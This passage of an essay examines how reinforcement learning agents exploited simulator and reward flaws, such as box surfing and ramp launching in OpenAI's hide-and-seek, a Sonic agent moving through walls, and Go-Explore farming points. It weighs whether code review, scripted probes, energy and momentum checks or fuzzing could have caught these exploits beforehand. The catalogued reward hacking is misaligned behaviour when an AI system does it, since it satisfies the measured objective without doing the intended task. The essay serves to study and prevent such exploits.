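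*Specification Gaming Examples* describes several other game exploits in one line each and cites the original sources. In OpenAI's 2018 Retro Contest, a reinforcement learning algorithm moved through the walls of a Sonic level, which let it get further right and score more. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent called Go-Explore used a particular sequence of actions to stay in the treasure room indefinitely and collect unlimited points. Another agent in the same game made a key reappear, apparently through a flaw in the emulator, the program that imitates the original console. According to the entry, however, this may be an intentional feature of the game.

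The list also includes a real case similar to the driving-game reset. In 2013 a program called PlayFun deliberately died in Bubble Bobble because the game then moved its character to the restart point. Respawning worked as coded, so this was a design gap. An auditor of any environment with a reset command could have used this case as a reason to check for the same exploit.

### Simulators learned from recordings

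Some researchers now train a neural network on recordings to predict how a robot's environment will change, then use that network as the simulator for training the policy. Gaps in the data can cause faults in such a simulator even if its code is correct.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines learned simulators for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The simulators rebuilt for the study accurately predicted recordings left out of their training data, but policies trained in them were useless. The 10,000 rows of recorded data included no falls, so the network that predicts the end of an episode had no example of one. In the simulators built from a single network, at most about one in 512 imagined episodes (0.2 per cent) ended in a fall. The same policies fell in all 80 episodes when the researchers ran them in a physics simulation.

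The failed policies had reached states where the network's predictions were unreliable. Their simulated states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the original authors' policy. Accuracy on held-out recordings did not reveal this, because those recordings also showed a robot that walked well. Counting the falls in the data would probably have revealed the gap in coverage before anyone trained a policy.

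Agents were exploiting flaws in learned simulators well before 2026. *Specification Gaming Examples* quotes an account of a 2018 experiment by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber in which an agent practised dodging fireballs in a learned imitation of a video game. The agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some episodes. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving in a certain way.

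### How far to trust the record

These stories don't show how often each kind of fault occurs. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on digital-evolution mailing lists and chose their 32 from 90 submissions, calling the result a "greatest hits" collection. Such a collection would probably include a robot that wiggles up a wall but leave out one that walks 2 per cent too fast because of inaccurate contact forces, even if the second kind is far more common. Lehman and colleagues suggest that a survey could measure how often researchers in the field are surprised, but they did not carry one out.

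The lists are also not independent records. More than a dozen entries in *Specification Gaming Examples* credit Lehman and colleagues' collection. Retelling can also obscure the cause of an exploit. In box surfing, the physics engine correctly computed the motion from the forces that the game gave it, but *AI Finds A Way* describes the behavior as exploiting a bug in the physics simulator. An auditor who relied on that description would test MuJoCo rather than the grab action.

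The record also leaves out every bug that somebody caught before training. Suppose a team's tests find 18 of the 20 faults in a simulator, and agents later exploit the other two. Only those two become anecdotes, and a reader who knows only about them will conclude that the tests were useless. Lehman and colleagues also note that academic authors usually report their final, successful experiments as if they had run no others. Many exploits must have gone unreported for this reason.

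The record also omits exploits that nobody noticed, which biases it in the opposite direction. If the Tsukuba supervisor had accepted the graph, the flying robot would have counted as a good result. Exploits that look like competent play are the hardest for an auditor to recognise, so a collection of spectacular ones may make auditing seem easier than it is.

The stories are still a fair source of tests, since an auditor could have read them at the time. Lehman and colleagues circulated a version of their collection in 2018, the year before OpenAI published the hide-and-seek results. It included robots that sank into the ground or climbed walls, which is reason enough to push a ramp into the corners of an arena and check whether it stays inside. None of its examples involved an agent moving the object it was standing on.

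## Could reading the code have revealed the exploits?

No earlier anecdote would have led an auditor to box surfing, but the rules that made it possible were in the program from the start. Such exploits are hard to find by reading code because it is much easier to see what each line does than what all the lines together allow.

### Numbers and rewards without limits

The easiest faults to find involve numbers that don't fit in the memory set aside for them. Suppose a simulator stores a braking force in 16 bits, which can hold whole numbers from 0 to 65,535. If the force reaches 65,536, the stored value rolls over to 0. A reviewer can find this by reading the line that sets aside the memory and the line that computes the force, then working out how large the force can get.

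Robert Feldt's aircraft-brake simulator had this kind of fault, so a review would probably have caught it. A reviewer could have asked how large each stored number can get without suspecting anything about brakes. Asking the same question would have revealed the fault in the tic-tac-toe programs that enlarged their boards to fit any move, however distant. Both conclusions are inferred from the causes of the faults, since nobody reported reviewing those programs beforehand.

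Rewards can lack limits too. Without the boundary penalty in hide-and-seek, a hider earns +1 for being out of sight at any distance from the arena. A reviewer who reads that formula and looks for the easiest way to stay out of sight will soon see that the hider can run away.

Baker and colleagues were more careful in a variant that rewarded hiders for eating food. They set preconditions, which must be true before an action works or is rewarded. Hiders could eat only after the preparation phase, and only when every hider was hidden and the food was close and visible. Baker and colleagues explain that hiders could not simply chase food, because they got no reward for it while a seeker could see any of them.

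A missing precondition is harder to spot than an overflow because every line the reviewer reads may be correct.

### Moving and grabbing

The environment code that Baker and colleagues published handles grabbing in one short function. By default, an agent can grab an object if

d ≤ 1.7 · b

where d is the distance from the agent's centre to the nearest point of the object, and b is the standard box size. The function picks the closest object within reach and switches on a weld, a MuJoCo constraint that holds two bodies in a fixed position relative to each other. The weld normally preserves whatever position the agent and the object were in when the grab began.

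This function doesn't check what the agent is standing on. When an agent stands on a box, d is just the agent's radius, so the box is probably within reach and is usually the closest object. If the agent grabs it, the weld fixes the agent to the top of the box.

The function also doesn't check that the object is in front of the agent, although the published rules require this. OpenAI built the game from stacked pieces of code called wrappers, each of which adds a rule or changes an action, so that check has to come from elsewhere. A reviewer who wants to know whether an agent can grab the box beneath it must follow the grab command through the whole stack.

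A reviewer could spot the exploit by considering the move action and the grab function together. The move action also works off the ground, and the weld made by grabbing passes the force on the agent to the box, so an agent can move a box while standing on it. A reviewer who considered each separately might conclude only that agents can steer in mid-air, as characters in many video games can, and that they can hold a box they are standing on, which sounds useless.

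A reviewer can look for such combinations by asking what each force in the program pushes against. The move action pushes against nothing, so it acts like an invisible rope pulling the agent. The reviewer should then ask what the agent can attach itself to while it is being pulled, which includes the box under its feet. Both questions follow from physics and the list of actions, so a reviewer could have asked them without hindsight and would probably have found box surfing.

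Even a reviewer who found an exploit in the code might not have predicted how much it would matter. A reviewer could have reported that agents can move a box while standing on it and still ranked this as a curiosity, because seekers had little reason to "surf" on boxes until hiders learned to lock the ramps far from their forts.

### A fault that nobody exploited

Reading the code also reveals faults that had no reported effect on play. The published lock function offers four versions of the locking rule, and only one matches the team-based rule in the paper. According to a comment in the code, that version locks an object only if all nearby agents want to lock it.

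In the code, however, an agent can block an object from being locked by standing near it without choosing to lock it, but only if the agent belongs to the team that last locked the object. At the start of an episode nobody has locked anything, so the program treats agent 0 as the last to have locked each object. Agent 0's team can therefore stop its opponents from locking an untouched box, but the opponents cannot do the same.

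A reviewer should report the locking fault because the code doesn't match its comment. But Baker and colleagues describe no strategy that depends on the fault, and the advantage it gives is probably small. Box surfing involved no such mismatch, so a reviewer who only compared the code with its comments would have reported the locking fault and missed the surfing.

The lock function is also missing a precondition, since it fixes an object in place without checking that the object is resting on anything. If an agent could knock a box off a ramp and lock it while it fell, the box would apparently stay in the air.

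### What freezing an agent switches off

In the food protection game, hiders pushed the frozen seekers into a corner and walled them in. A reviewer could have anticipated this by checking how the program froze the seekers. A game can freeze an agent by ignoring its commands or by fixing its body in place, and only the second prevents other agents from pushing it.

Another OpenAI game, built partly from the same code, shows how easy it is to confuse neutralizing an agent's commands with holding its body in place. Its agents compete for food and attack one another. According to a description in the code, an agent that dies goes to the edge of the play area and is "held in place" for a number of steps. The program moves the agent there and replaces its commands with neutral ones, but nothing holds its body, so another agent could presumably shove it somewhere else.

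The pushing in the food protection game suggests that its freeze worked in much the same way. If so, the cause was visible in a few lines of code, and a reviewer only had to compare the freeze's intended effect with the commands the program disabled. Predicting the whole strategy would have been much harder, but the designers didn't need to predict it to decide whether to make the seekers immovable.

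Even choosing a neutral command can go wrong. The program for the other game does this by picking the middle setting for each action. That works for movement, which has 11 settings along each axis, with no push in the middle. But agents also choose between attacking, eating and doing nothing, in that order, so the middle option is eating. A dead agent next to food therefore seems to keep trying to eat it. This may never matter, because the agent gains no health while dead, but a reviewer would have to check the neutral setting for every action separately.

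Turning every command off can cause a different problem in hide-and-seek. The lock function treats a missing lock command from a nearby agent on the right team as a request to unlock. If the game froze a hider beside its own locked box by switching off all the hider's commands, the hider would unlock the box. The freeze rule and the lock rule each make sense separately, so a reviewer has to read them together to notice the problem.

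### Contact errors

Errors in the engine's contact solver are much harder to find by reading the code. Suppose an engine separates overlapping objects by the shortest route, and a ramp overlaps a wall 20 centimetres thick. If the ramp's leading edge is 3 centimetres into the wall, the engine pushes the ramp back the way it came. But if agents force the edge 12 centimetres in, the far side is closer, so the engine pushes the ramp out through the wall.

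Choosing the shortest route and allowing a small overlap are both reasonable rules, but they cause trouble when agents push hard enough to make the overlap large. A reviewer would have to work out how deep a ramp can go when two agents force it into a corner. That depends on the masses, the friction, the angle and the solver settings, and nobody can work it out reliably by reading the code. The hiders who forced ramps out of the arena may have used a different fault, but a reviewer would probably have missed it for similar reasons.

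A simulator's settings are more useful to read than its solver. A reviewer can compare how far the fastest body travels in one time step with the thickness of the thinnest wall. A body moving at 20 metres per second covers 20 centimetres in a hundredth of a second, so an engine that checks for contact only once per step might miss a wall thinner than that. This comparison would not help with a ramp that agents push slowly into a corner.

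Ramp launching depends even more on the cause. If the physics was correct and the seekers were simply fast, a reviewer could have estimated the height they would reach above the top of the ramp:

height = (v · sin θ)² / 2g

Here v is the seeker's speed as it leaves the ramp, θ is the slope of the ramp and g is gravity. At 6 metres per second on a 45-degree ramp, with g at 10 metres per second squared, a seeker rises another 90 centimetres. The reviewer must take g from the simulator's settings because it can differ from Earth's value. OpenAI's other game sets it to 50, about five times Earth's value, which would reduce the rise to 18 centimetres.

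If a faulty contact force caused the launch, the reviewer would have wrongly concluded from the same calculation that the walls were high enough to stop the seekers from flying over them.

### Who does the reading

The people who wrote an environment know its code best, but knowing what each rule is for can make it harder for them to see other uses. Baker and colleagues credit four of their team with designing the hide-and-seek environment or its variants, and a fifth with preparing the code for release. They knew that agents exploit simulators, since they cite the 2018 version of Lehman and colleagues' collection, but they still expected nothing new after ramp defence. In its post on the experiment, OpenAI concedes that building environments "is not easy" and that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit them.

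This is only weak evidence against code review, since nobody reported sitting down with the code to look for exploits.

A language model can help with the tedious parts of a review, such as tracing a grab command through every wrapper and considering each pair of actions. A person might stop doing this carefully after an hour. The model still needs the right instructions, because if asked only whether the code matches the comments, it is unlikely to mention box surfing.

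Hide-and-seek is a poor test of how well language models can find exploits by reading code. Box surfing has been public since 2019, so a current model's training data very likely describes it, and the model could name the exploit without analysing the code. Renaming the boxes and ramps would not fully solve the problem, since the model might still recognise the game. A fair test needs a new environment with no published exploits, and reviewers who commit to their findings before the agents start training.

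### Can anyone know what a program will do without running it?

Lehman and colleagues attribute the surprises in digital evolution partly to theoretical limits on predicting what a program will do. The standard argument for those limits, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936, concerns whether a program ever stops.

Suppose somebody writes a perfect predictor, which takes any program and any input and correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever". Somebody could then use it to write a program called Contrary. Contrary takes a program and uses the predictor to check what that program does when its input is its own code. Contrary then does the opposite of the prediction, running forever if the output is "stops" and stopping if the output is "runs forever".

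When Contrary receives its own code as input, it runs forever if the predictor's output is "stops" and stops if the output is "runs forever". The predictor is wrong either way, so a perfect predictor cannot exist.

The argument extends to exploits. Somebody could write a game in which a wall disappears if another program stops. A method that found every exploit in every game would have to determine whether the wall ever disappears, and therefore whether the other program ever stops. No method can do that for all programs.

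This is still a weak objection to code review. The result rules out a single method that works on every program, but a reviewer may still be able to understand a particular one, and designers don't usually make their games hard to review on purpose.

Strictly speaking, hide-and-seek isn't even the kind of program that the argument covers. Every episode ends after 240 steps, and the computer stores every number with limited precision, so in principle somebody could work through every possible episode. The obstacle is the number of them. Suppose the two movement forces and the torque have 11 settings each, as they do in OpenAI's other game. Grabbing and locking can each be on or off, so an agent has

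11³ × 2² = 5,324

possible combinations at every step. Over the 144 steps after the preparation phase, a single agent has 5,324¹⁴⁴ possible sequences of actions, a number with 537 digits. Full training covers almost none of them.

A reviewer can still establish some facts about all of these sequences at once. For example, reading a few lines of code is enough to verify, without simulation, the rule that seekers cannot unlock an object that hiders have locked. In the version of the lock function that matches the paper, an object unlocks during play only when a nearby agent on the locker's team isn't choosing to lock it. The program changes its record of who locked an object only when an agent newly locks it. Opponents therefore cannot unlock the object through this function with any sequence of actions.

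Reading the code shows the rule for locking a box but not how firmly the lock holds in the simulation. The program locks a box by limiting the movement of its joints, and MuJoCo enforces those limits with forces, so a hard enough shove might still shift a locked box slightly.

Trying to prove that something is impossible can also reveal an exploit. Suppose a reviewer tries to prove that an agent cannot move a box it is standing on. The proof needs a condition in the move or grab action that rules this out, and the published game has no such condition in either. A failed proof doesn't establish that agents will surf, but it gives the reviewer a specific behaviour to try. Someone has to think of the property before trying to prove it, and the designers missed surfing for that reason rather than because of Turing's result.

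### Simulators with no rules to read

These methods mostly fail when the simulator is a neural network trained on recordings. Its predictions come from a huge set of learned numbers, none of which is a rule about walls or boxes, so a reviewer has no written rules to check for a missing precondition.

People still write the reward formula and the code around the network that prepares the recordings, and a reviewer can check both for overflows and missing limits. The recordings themselves deserve the closest reading, because a reviewer can see gaps in them, such as the lack of falls in the ANYmal D data.

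If a network learned to simulate hide-and-seek only from recordings of the first 100 million episodes, hardly any of those recordings would show an agent holding a box while standing on it. When a seeker tried this in the learned simulator, the network might predict that the box stays still, that it slides across the floor, or that the seeker floats away without it. A reviewer could search the recordings and find that they contain too few examples to settle the prediction, but would have to run the network to find out what it predicts.

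## Could scripted tests and conservation checks have revealed them?

Running a simulator can show some things that reading its code can't, such as how deep a ramp sinks into a wall when two agents push it. A short script can place the ramp, apply the push and measure the result without a trained agent, but the auditor still has to decide whether the result is wrong. For physics, the auditor can check whether energy came from nowhere or solid objects passed through each other. To test the game's rules, the auditor has to work out what to check from the list of actions.

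### Slow springs and fast ones

Explicit Euler, a simple method that updates a position with the old velocity, multiplies the energy of a simulated spring by (1 + h²ω²) at every step, where h is the time step and ω is the spring's angular frequency. An auditor could look for this fault by stretching a spring, releasing it and comparing its energy one simulated second later. The test may miss the fault if the spring oscillates slowly, because the energy gain may be too small to detect.

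| Spring's frequency ω, radians per second | Energy after 1 second, steps of 0.01 s | Energy after 1 second, steps of 0.005 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 times the start | 1.005 times |
| 10 | 2.7 times | 1.65 times |
| 20 | 50 times | 7.3 times |

With a tolerance of 5 per cent, the slowest spring passes and the auditor concludes that the engine is fine. Over t seconds the energy grows by a factor of roughly e^(hω²t), so doubling the frequency ω has the same effect as quadrupling the time step h. This explains why Sims's swimmers gained so much from twitching.

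Small bodies make the problem worse. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, ω² equals k/m. Halving every dimension of a body part cuts its mass to an eighth, so on the same spring ω² becomes eight times as large and a gain of 1 per cent a second becomes about 8 per cent. An auditor should therefore test the lightest part on the stiffest joint that the simulator allows. Testers routinely try extreme values, so an auditor would not need to know about the twitching creatures to think of this test.

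The table also includes a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. The auditor runs the same scene at the original time step and at half that step, then compares the results. They barely differ for the slow spring but differ a great deal for the fast ones, which shows that the time step is affecting the physics.

Modern engines mostly avoid explicit Euler. DART's *Numerical Methods Primer* describes a default step that uses the new velocity instead, a recipe called semi-implicit Euler. MuJoCo also uses it by default. It doesn't keep the energy of a spring exactly constant, but it does preserve

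v² + ω²x² − hω²xv

and this differs from (twice) the true energy only in the last term. With h at 0.01 and ω at 10, a spring released from rest wobbles by about 5 per cent around its starting energy and never drifts away. An auditor who set a tolerance of 1 per cent would reject this recipe, although the wobble gives an agent very little to exploit. It is better to look for growth over many swings.

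### What engine developers test

Published tests of energy drift do not cover the situations that agents exploited. DeepMind's *engine_forward_test.cc*, a test file from MuJoCo 2.2.2, includes a test that swings a pendulum for 500 steps with each of three integration methods. Perfect conservation would leave the energy at zero. The test requires Runge-Kutta, which computes the forces several times per step, to end closer to zero than an implicit method, and the implicit method to end closer than Euler. It sets no limit on the error, so it would still pass if a programming mistake made all three errors ten times larger.

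Another test in the file sends a motor a command ten times larger than the engine's maximum value and checks that a warning appears. So MuJoCo's developers tested extreme values, at least for commands. Later versions may test energy more strictly.

In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (2015), Erez, Tassa and Todorov compared five engines, including their own, MuJoCo. They note that typical robots don't conserve energy, momentum or any other known quantity, so they needed a test that didn't rely on a conservation law. They ran each engine with steps of 1/64 of a millisecond, used the result as that engine's reference, and measured how far the bodies strayed from it as the step grew to 32 milliseconds. They compared only short stretches of motion, because small differences between two runs can grow even when the physics is correct.

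In their hardest scene, a robot hand grips a capsule while the arm swings. In every engine they tried here, the hand held the capsule when the time steps were short enough. The longest step that worked was 16 milliseconds in MuJoCo, 2 in PhysX, 1/4 in ODE and 1/32 in Bullet. With longer steps, they write, the engines in effect simulate different physics, in which the hand can't hold the object. An agent trained with those longer steps learns to act under the different physics.

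To treat the engines equally, Erez and colleagues left out boxes and allowed collisions only between spheres, capsules and a flat floor. The hide-and-seek environment, by contrast, is full of boxes, ramps and walls. They also turned off contact, joint limits and motors for their energy tests.

Two developers of a rival engine, RaiSim, later ran a similar comparison, Legged Robotics' *SimBenchmark*. It includes bouncing balls, rolling objects and a four-legged robot, and measures energy, momentum and how far bodies sink into each other. Two of its tests involve elastic collisions, which would be useful for finding contacts that create energy. MuJoCo has no result in either, because its soft contacts don't let the user control how elastic a collision is.

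In most of its tests, the benchmark also left out a likely source of free energy, the extra force with which several engines push overlapping bodies apart. Legged Robotics explains that the developers set this force to zero because it is artificial and a system under it doesn't conserve energy or momentum. That is sensible for comparing the underlying solvers, but an agent trains with the force switched on, so an auditor has to test with it on too.

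### Accounting for the agent's push

Agents that push themselves around add energy to the scene all the time. MuJoCo's documentation treats constant energy as a strict test only when contacts, motors and losses such as friction are switched off. With everything on, an auditor can still insist that the energy never rises by more than the agents put in:

ΔE ≤ Σ (F·v + τ·Ω)·h

Here ΔE is the change in the scene's total kinetic and potential energy, F and τ are the force and torque that an agent applies to itself, and v and Ω are its velocity and rate of turning. Multiplying by the time step h gives the work done in one step, and the sum runs over all agents and steps. Friction and collisions can only remove energy, so in a sound engine the left side is usually smaller than the right. MuJoCo has an option to compute the scene's energy, so the check takes a few lines of code.

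Consider the seekers who launched themselves from ramps. Suppose a 10-kilogram seeker reaches the foot of a ramp at 3 metres per second and stops pushing. It can rise by at most

v² / 2g = 3² / (2 × 9.81) ≈ 0.46 metres

If the script records a rise of 1 metre, the contact solver must have added the extra energy, and the auditor has found an engine error.

If the seeker keeps pushing as it climbs, the limit goes up. A push of 100 newtons over one horizontal metre adds 100 joules to the 45 the seeker already had, which is enough to lift it 1.48 metres. A launch to 1.4 metres would then pass, as it should if the push supplied the energy. But it would also pass if friction had used up most of that energy and a faulty contact had replaced it. The auditor can remove much of this doubt by stopping the push at the foot of the ramp.

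Whether these checks would have caught the launch depends on its cause, which is unknown. If the contact solver added the energy, the energy balance check would have flagged the launch, provided the script ran the seeker at the ramp in a way that triggered it. The check would have passed a launch powered by the agent's own push, even if the designers never wanted seekers to fly over walls.

Soft contacts complicate energy checks because overlapping bodies store energy like a compressed spring and release it as they separate. A scripted test that starts with a seeker pressed hard into a ramp may therefore show a false energy gain. No bodies should be pressed together when energy is measured at the start and end of the test.

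This check would probably have caught several older exploits easily. Sims's jumping creatures and the soft robots that vibrated across the floor both gained energy that their own movements can't account for. However, the check would have missed the soft robots' exploit if the auditor had tested only large robots, which ran with shorter time steps. Nobody ran the check, so these conclusions rest on the reported causes of the exploits.

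An engine can also be wrong without creating energy. Erez and colleagues write that game engines often add artificial damping to stay stable, and a simulator that only loses energy will always pass a check for added energy. Objects that hang in mid-air also pass, because their energy is constant. This can happen in MuJoCo, which can save computing time by putting resting objects to "sleep". According to its documentation, objects that start asleep may float until something wakes them. A script that dropped every object from a small height would reveal the problem.

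### Box surfing and the missing reaction

Box surfing passes an energy-balance check. If a 10-kilogram agent surfs on a 20-kilogram box, with a push of 100 newtons against 40 newtons of friction, the pair travels 1 metre in the first second and reaches 2 metres per second. The agent has then done 100 joules of work, which equals the 60 joules of kinetic energy gained plus the 40 joules lost to friction. Halving the time step also changes almost nothing.

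A momentum check is more revealing. In that second, the agent and the box gain 60 newton-seconds of forward momentum. Apart from the air, only the floor touches them from outside, and its friction takes away 40 newton-seconds. The move action must therefore have added 100 newton-seconds, because it pushes the agent forward without pushing anything else back.

But the same 100 is missing when an agent moves across the floor normally, which is harmless because the ground wouldn't have moved. A momentum check would therefore raise an alarm at nearly every step of the game. An auditor would soon exempt the move action to stop the alarms, and box surfing would again go undetected.

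A narrower exemption would work if it excused the missing push only while the agent stands on something that can't move, since only then is it safe to ignore the reaction. The alarm would then go off whenever an agent pushed itself along on top of an unlocked box. It would also go off when an agent climbed an unlocked ramp or steered in mid-air, so someone would have to sort through the results. I think many auditors would settle for the broad exemption, because it is a single line and stops the alarms.

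### Pushing a ramp into a corner

A script can push a ramp into a corner, as the hiders reportedly did, and then check whether the ramp is still inside the arena. This check requires no physics calculations and also detects a ramp that goes over the wall.

A scripted test could miss the angle at which the ramp gets through. If the ramp gets through only within a 2-degree range, a script that tests every 15 degrees has about a 13 per cent chance of hitting it. Testing every degree takes 360 short runs, which a computer can finish quickly. Adding three strengths of push and a choice of one or two agents brings the total to 2,160 runs, still very few compared with the hundreds of millions of episodes in the experiment's training.

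Measuring the overlap gives the auditor an earlier warning than checking position alone. If the engine separates bodies by the shortest route, a ramp that sinks 8 centimetres into a 20-centimetre wall comes back out on the side it entered, so the position check passes. But the ramp was only 2 centimetres from the halfway point, beyond which the engine would push it out the far side. An auditor who sees the overlap will want to repeat the test with more force.

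*Predictable behavior during contact simulation* compares four engines, including MuJoCo, on whether small changes in the starting conditions lead to predictable changes in the outcome. An auditor could run a similar test by turning the ramp one degree at a time and looking for a sudden jump in its final position. A jump is a reason to look at the recording, but it doesn't prove that the engine is wrong, because real contacts sometimes jump too (a coin balanced on its edge can fall either way).

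MuJoCo can also check its contact solver during ordinary play. It calculates the forces needed to produce the motion it has just computed and compares them with the forces it applied. Any difference means that the solver stopped before converging. This check would reveal a ramp that escaped because the solver stopped too early, but not one that escaped because the contacts were too soft.

Layout also matters because the hide-and-seek environment generates a new arena for every episode. Baker and colleagues found that all six stages of strategy emerged with random walls, but only two emerged in one-against-one games without walls. A ramp that stays inside the arena when pushed into one corner may leave through another, so the script should run in many arenas.

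### Actions and situations

Physics checks can't detect a flawed scoring rule if the simulated physics is correct. Taylor and Massey scored their simulated creatures by how far the centre of mass moved, and some creatures evolved to start folded up and then unfold in one direction, which moved the centre of mass without taking the creature anywhere. A scripted probe could have caught this by scoring a body that unfolds in place, but someone would have had to anticipate that behaviour.

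A table is a more dependable way to think of such things. The auditor lists the agent's actions along the top and the situations it can be in down the side, and writes a question in every cell. For hide-and-seek it might look like this:

| Situation | Move | Grab | Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the ground | How fast can the agent go? | From how far away can it grab? | Can a hard shove shift a locked object? |
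| On a box | Does the box move too? | Can the agent hold the box beneath it? | Can it lock the box beneath it? |
| Against a wall | Does the agent stay on its side? | Does an object it is holding stay on its side? | Can it lock an object that overlaps the wall? |
| Frozen | Can anything move the agent? | Does it keep hold of an object? | Do its locked objects stay locked? |
| At the boundary | What does leaving cost? | What does taking an object out cost? | Can it lock an object outside? |

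An auditor can write a probe for each question in a few lines of code. MuJoCo makes it easy to set the state of a scene directly, so a script can put an agent on top of a box. But a script can also create states that no agent could reach, such as an agent standing on a box in an arena without ramps, and the auditor has to rule these out.

The tests in this table would miss box surfing because they try each action separately. An agent that moves while standing on a box will probably slide off it, and one that only grabs the box will stay where it is. The exploit appears only when the agent does both at once. The rules allow agents to combine actions, so a careful auditor would test the combinations too. Counting each action alone, three actions make seven combinations, which gives 35 probes over the five situations. In the probe that combines moving and grabbing on a box, the agent and the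 box would glide across the room together.

The test for the frozen row needs a second agent. A tester who thinks of freezing as a block on commands will tell a frozen seeker to move, see it stay still and record a pass. Baker and colleagues describe the seekers as "immobilized", and a tester who took that literally would check that a frozen seeker stays in place whatever happens around it, including when the script sends a hider into it. In the food protection game, the seeker would have slid away and the test would have failed.

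To test the boundary, the script has a hider grab a box and push outward for the whole episode. Before OpenAI added its penalty, the hider would have ended up far outside the arena without losing a point. The score alone might not have revealed this, because a hider standing behind a wall earns just as much if no seeker comes looking, so the script also has to record positions. Repeating the test with a ramp would show that the main game has no penalty for removing objects.

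### How the combinations multiply

A table with two sides covers only so much. Suppose the auditor instead lists eight features that a moment of play can have: moving, grabbing, locking, standing on a box, touching a wall, being frozen, crossing the boundary, and being pushed by another agent. The number of ways to choose k of them is

8! / (k! · (8 − k)!)

which gives 28 pairs, 56 triples and 70 groups of four.

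Testing every pair of features would expose the frozen seekers, because that exploit needs only two, being frozen and being pushed. Box surfing needs three (moving, grabbing and standing on a box), as does leaving with a box, so finding these would mean testing triples too. There are 84 pairs and triples in total, some of which make no sense and can be dropped. At ten minutes each, all 84 would take about 14 hours, which is little time for a team planning a training run on this scale.

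A richer game with 20 features would have 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 4,845 groups of four, and testing the triples alone would take 190 hours. Each combination also includes a range of speeds and angles, and a single probe tries only one of each. A script that pushes a ramp squarely into a wall would count as covering "grabbing, moving and touching a wall" but would have missed the exploit in the corner.

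The choice of features is the weakest point. Counting combinations works only for features on the list. If the auditor pictures agents only on the floor, "standing on a box" will not be on the list, and counting more combinations will not add it.

### Which probes would somebody have written?

Walking out of the arena is the easiest case. Testers routinely try the edges of an environment, and nothing in the reward formula kept the hiders inside. An auditor would very probably have written a test that tried to leave the arena, and a single run would have revealed the exploit, which trained hiders used only rarely.

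It is less certain that scripted tests would have caught agents pushing a frozen seeker. Nearly everyone would test the freeze, but many would do so only by having the frozen agent try to move. A tester who had listed "being pushed by another agent" as a feature would have found the problem, and that is a fairly natural thing to list for a game where several agents share a room.

Whether an audit would have revealed box surfing depends on the auditor's method. Bowen Baker told Inverse that it was probably what surprised the team most, so an auditor listing likely abuses from memory would probably have missed it too. Filling in a table of surfaces and actions might well have exposed it. The designers had put ramps in the game and expected seekers to climb them, so a list of surfaces on which an agent can stand would include the floor, the ramps and, with a little thought, the boxes. The auditor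 would then try every combination of actions on each surface, which is tedious but requires no insight.

For the ramp in the corner, an obvious check is whether every object stays inside the arena. Pushing the ramp at hundreds of different angles is a less obvious test, even to someone who knew the older stories about contact errors. A hurried auditor would probably have pushed it straight at a wall a few times and moved on.

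Measuring height would detect ramp launching better than checking the energy balance. Forts protect hiders only if seekers can't get over the walls, so it makes sense to test how high an agent can get with each object. A script that ran a seeker at a ramp and recorded its greatest height would detect a launch whether it came from a faulty contact or from the seeker's own push. The designers would then have to decide what height to flag, since they accepted seekers jumping into forts from ramps. The script might also have to try many angles before one produced a launch.

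## Could fuzzing the physics engine have revealed them?

A scripted test covers only the situations its author thought of, while a fuzzer can try thousands of others overnight. Someone still has to give the fuzzer an oracle, which is a way to decide whether the simulator behaved correctly in each situation.

Xiao and colleagues built a fuzzer called PhyFu for differentiable physics engines. Like other engines, these run simulations forwards, but they can also work backwards to calculate gradients. A gradient describes how a small change at the start of a simulation would change the end. For example, if a simulated robot throws a ball 10 centimetres short of its target, the gradient shows how much faster the throw should be.

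### How PhyFu works

A fuzzer needs valid starting states, and random sampling rarely produces them. When Xiao and colleagues chose a robot arm's joint angles at random, over 70 per cent of the resulting states were plainly impossible, for instance because the palm was inside a hard surface. Google's engine, Brax, simulated a partly underground arm without giving any warning.

PhyFu therefore begins with a state that a person has checked, usually the engine's default. It runs the simulation forwards under randomly varying forces and saves the states along the way as "seeds". If the engine is correct, every state it reaches from a valid start is also valid. A faulty engine may produce impossible seeds, but Xiao and colleagues accept these because a bug in the engine caused them.

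For each test, PhyFu simulates a seed for a fixed time under a random force. It then changes the seed slightly and simulates the new version under the same force. Finally, it uses the engine's gradients to adjust the changed seed in small steps until both simulations end in the same state.

Suppose the seed is a puck sliding across frictionless ice at 3 metres per second. After one second it has moved 3 metres. PhyFu raises the speed to 3.1 metres per second, and the puck ends up 10 centimetres further. If the gradient is correct, it indicates that the speed should be lower, and after some adjustments the speed returns to 3 metres per second.

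The backward oracle requires the two end states to converge. If the gradient has the wrong sign, the adjustments raise the speed to 3.2 and then 3.4, and the gap widens. PhyFu reports an error if the gap is still above a threshold after a set number of adjustments.

The forward oracle applies when the end states do match. Different starts must not lead to the same end, so the starts have to match too. PhyFu reports an error if

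‖s_T − s′_T‖ < ε_F while ‖s₀ − s′₀‖ > ε_I

where s₀ and s_T are the seed's start and end states, s′₀ and s′_T are those of the altered version, and the two ε values are tolerances. An engine that silently capped all speeds at 10 metres per second would fail this check. Pucks that started at 12 and 15 metres per second would finish in the same place at the same speed.

After each test, PhyFu reorders the remaining seeds by their distance from the nearest seed that caused no error. It tries the most distant first, on the theory that states near a harmless one are probably harmless too. This ordering increased the number of errors found in every scene, typically by 30 to 40 per cent and in one case by 195 per cent. Reordering added less than three hours to 192 hours of testing.

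### What the oracles assume

The forward oracle works only if the motion is deterministic, non-chaotic and frictionless, and the final state depends continuously on the initial state.

Friction makes the forward oracle unreliable because it erases information about the starting state. Suppose friction slows a sliding box by 5 metres per second every second. A box that starts at 2 metres per second slides 40 centimetres, and one that starts at 1 metre per second slides 10. If the slower box starts 30 centimetres ahead, both stop in the same place. The physics is correct, but the forward oracle would report an error. Bounces that lose energy have the same effect, since balls dropped onto one spot from different heights all come to rest there.

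Xiao and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that engines' support for friction is still immature and that many simulations set it to zero. Hide-and-seek can't set friction to zero, because its boxes have to stay where the hiders put them and much of the scene is at rest for much of the game.

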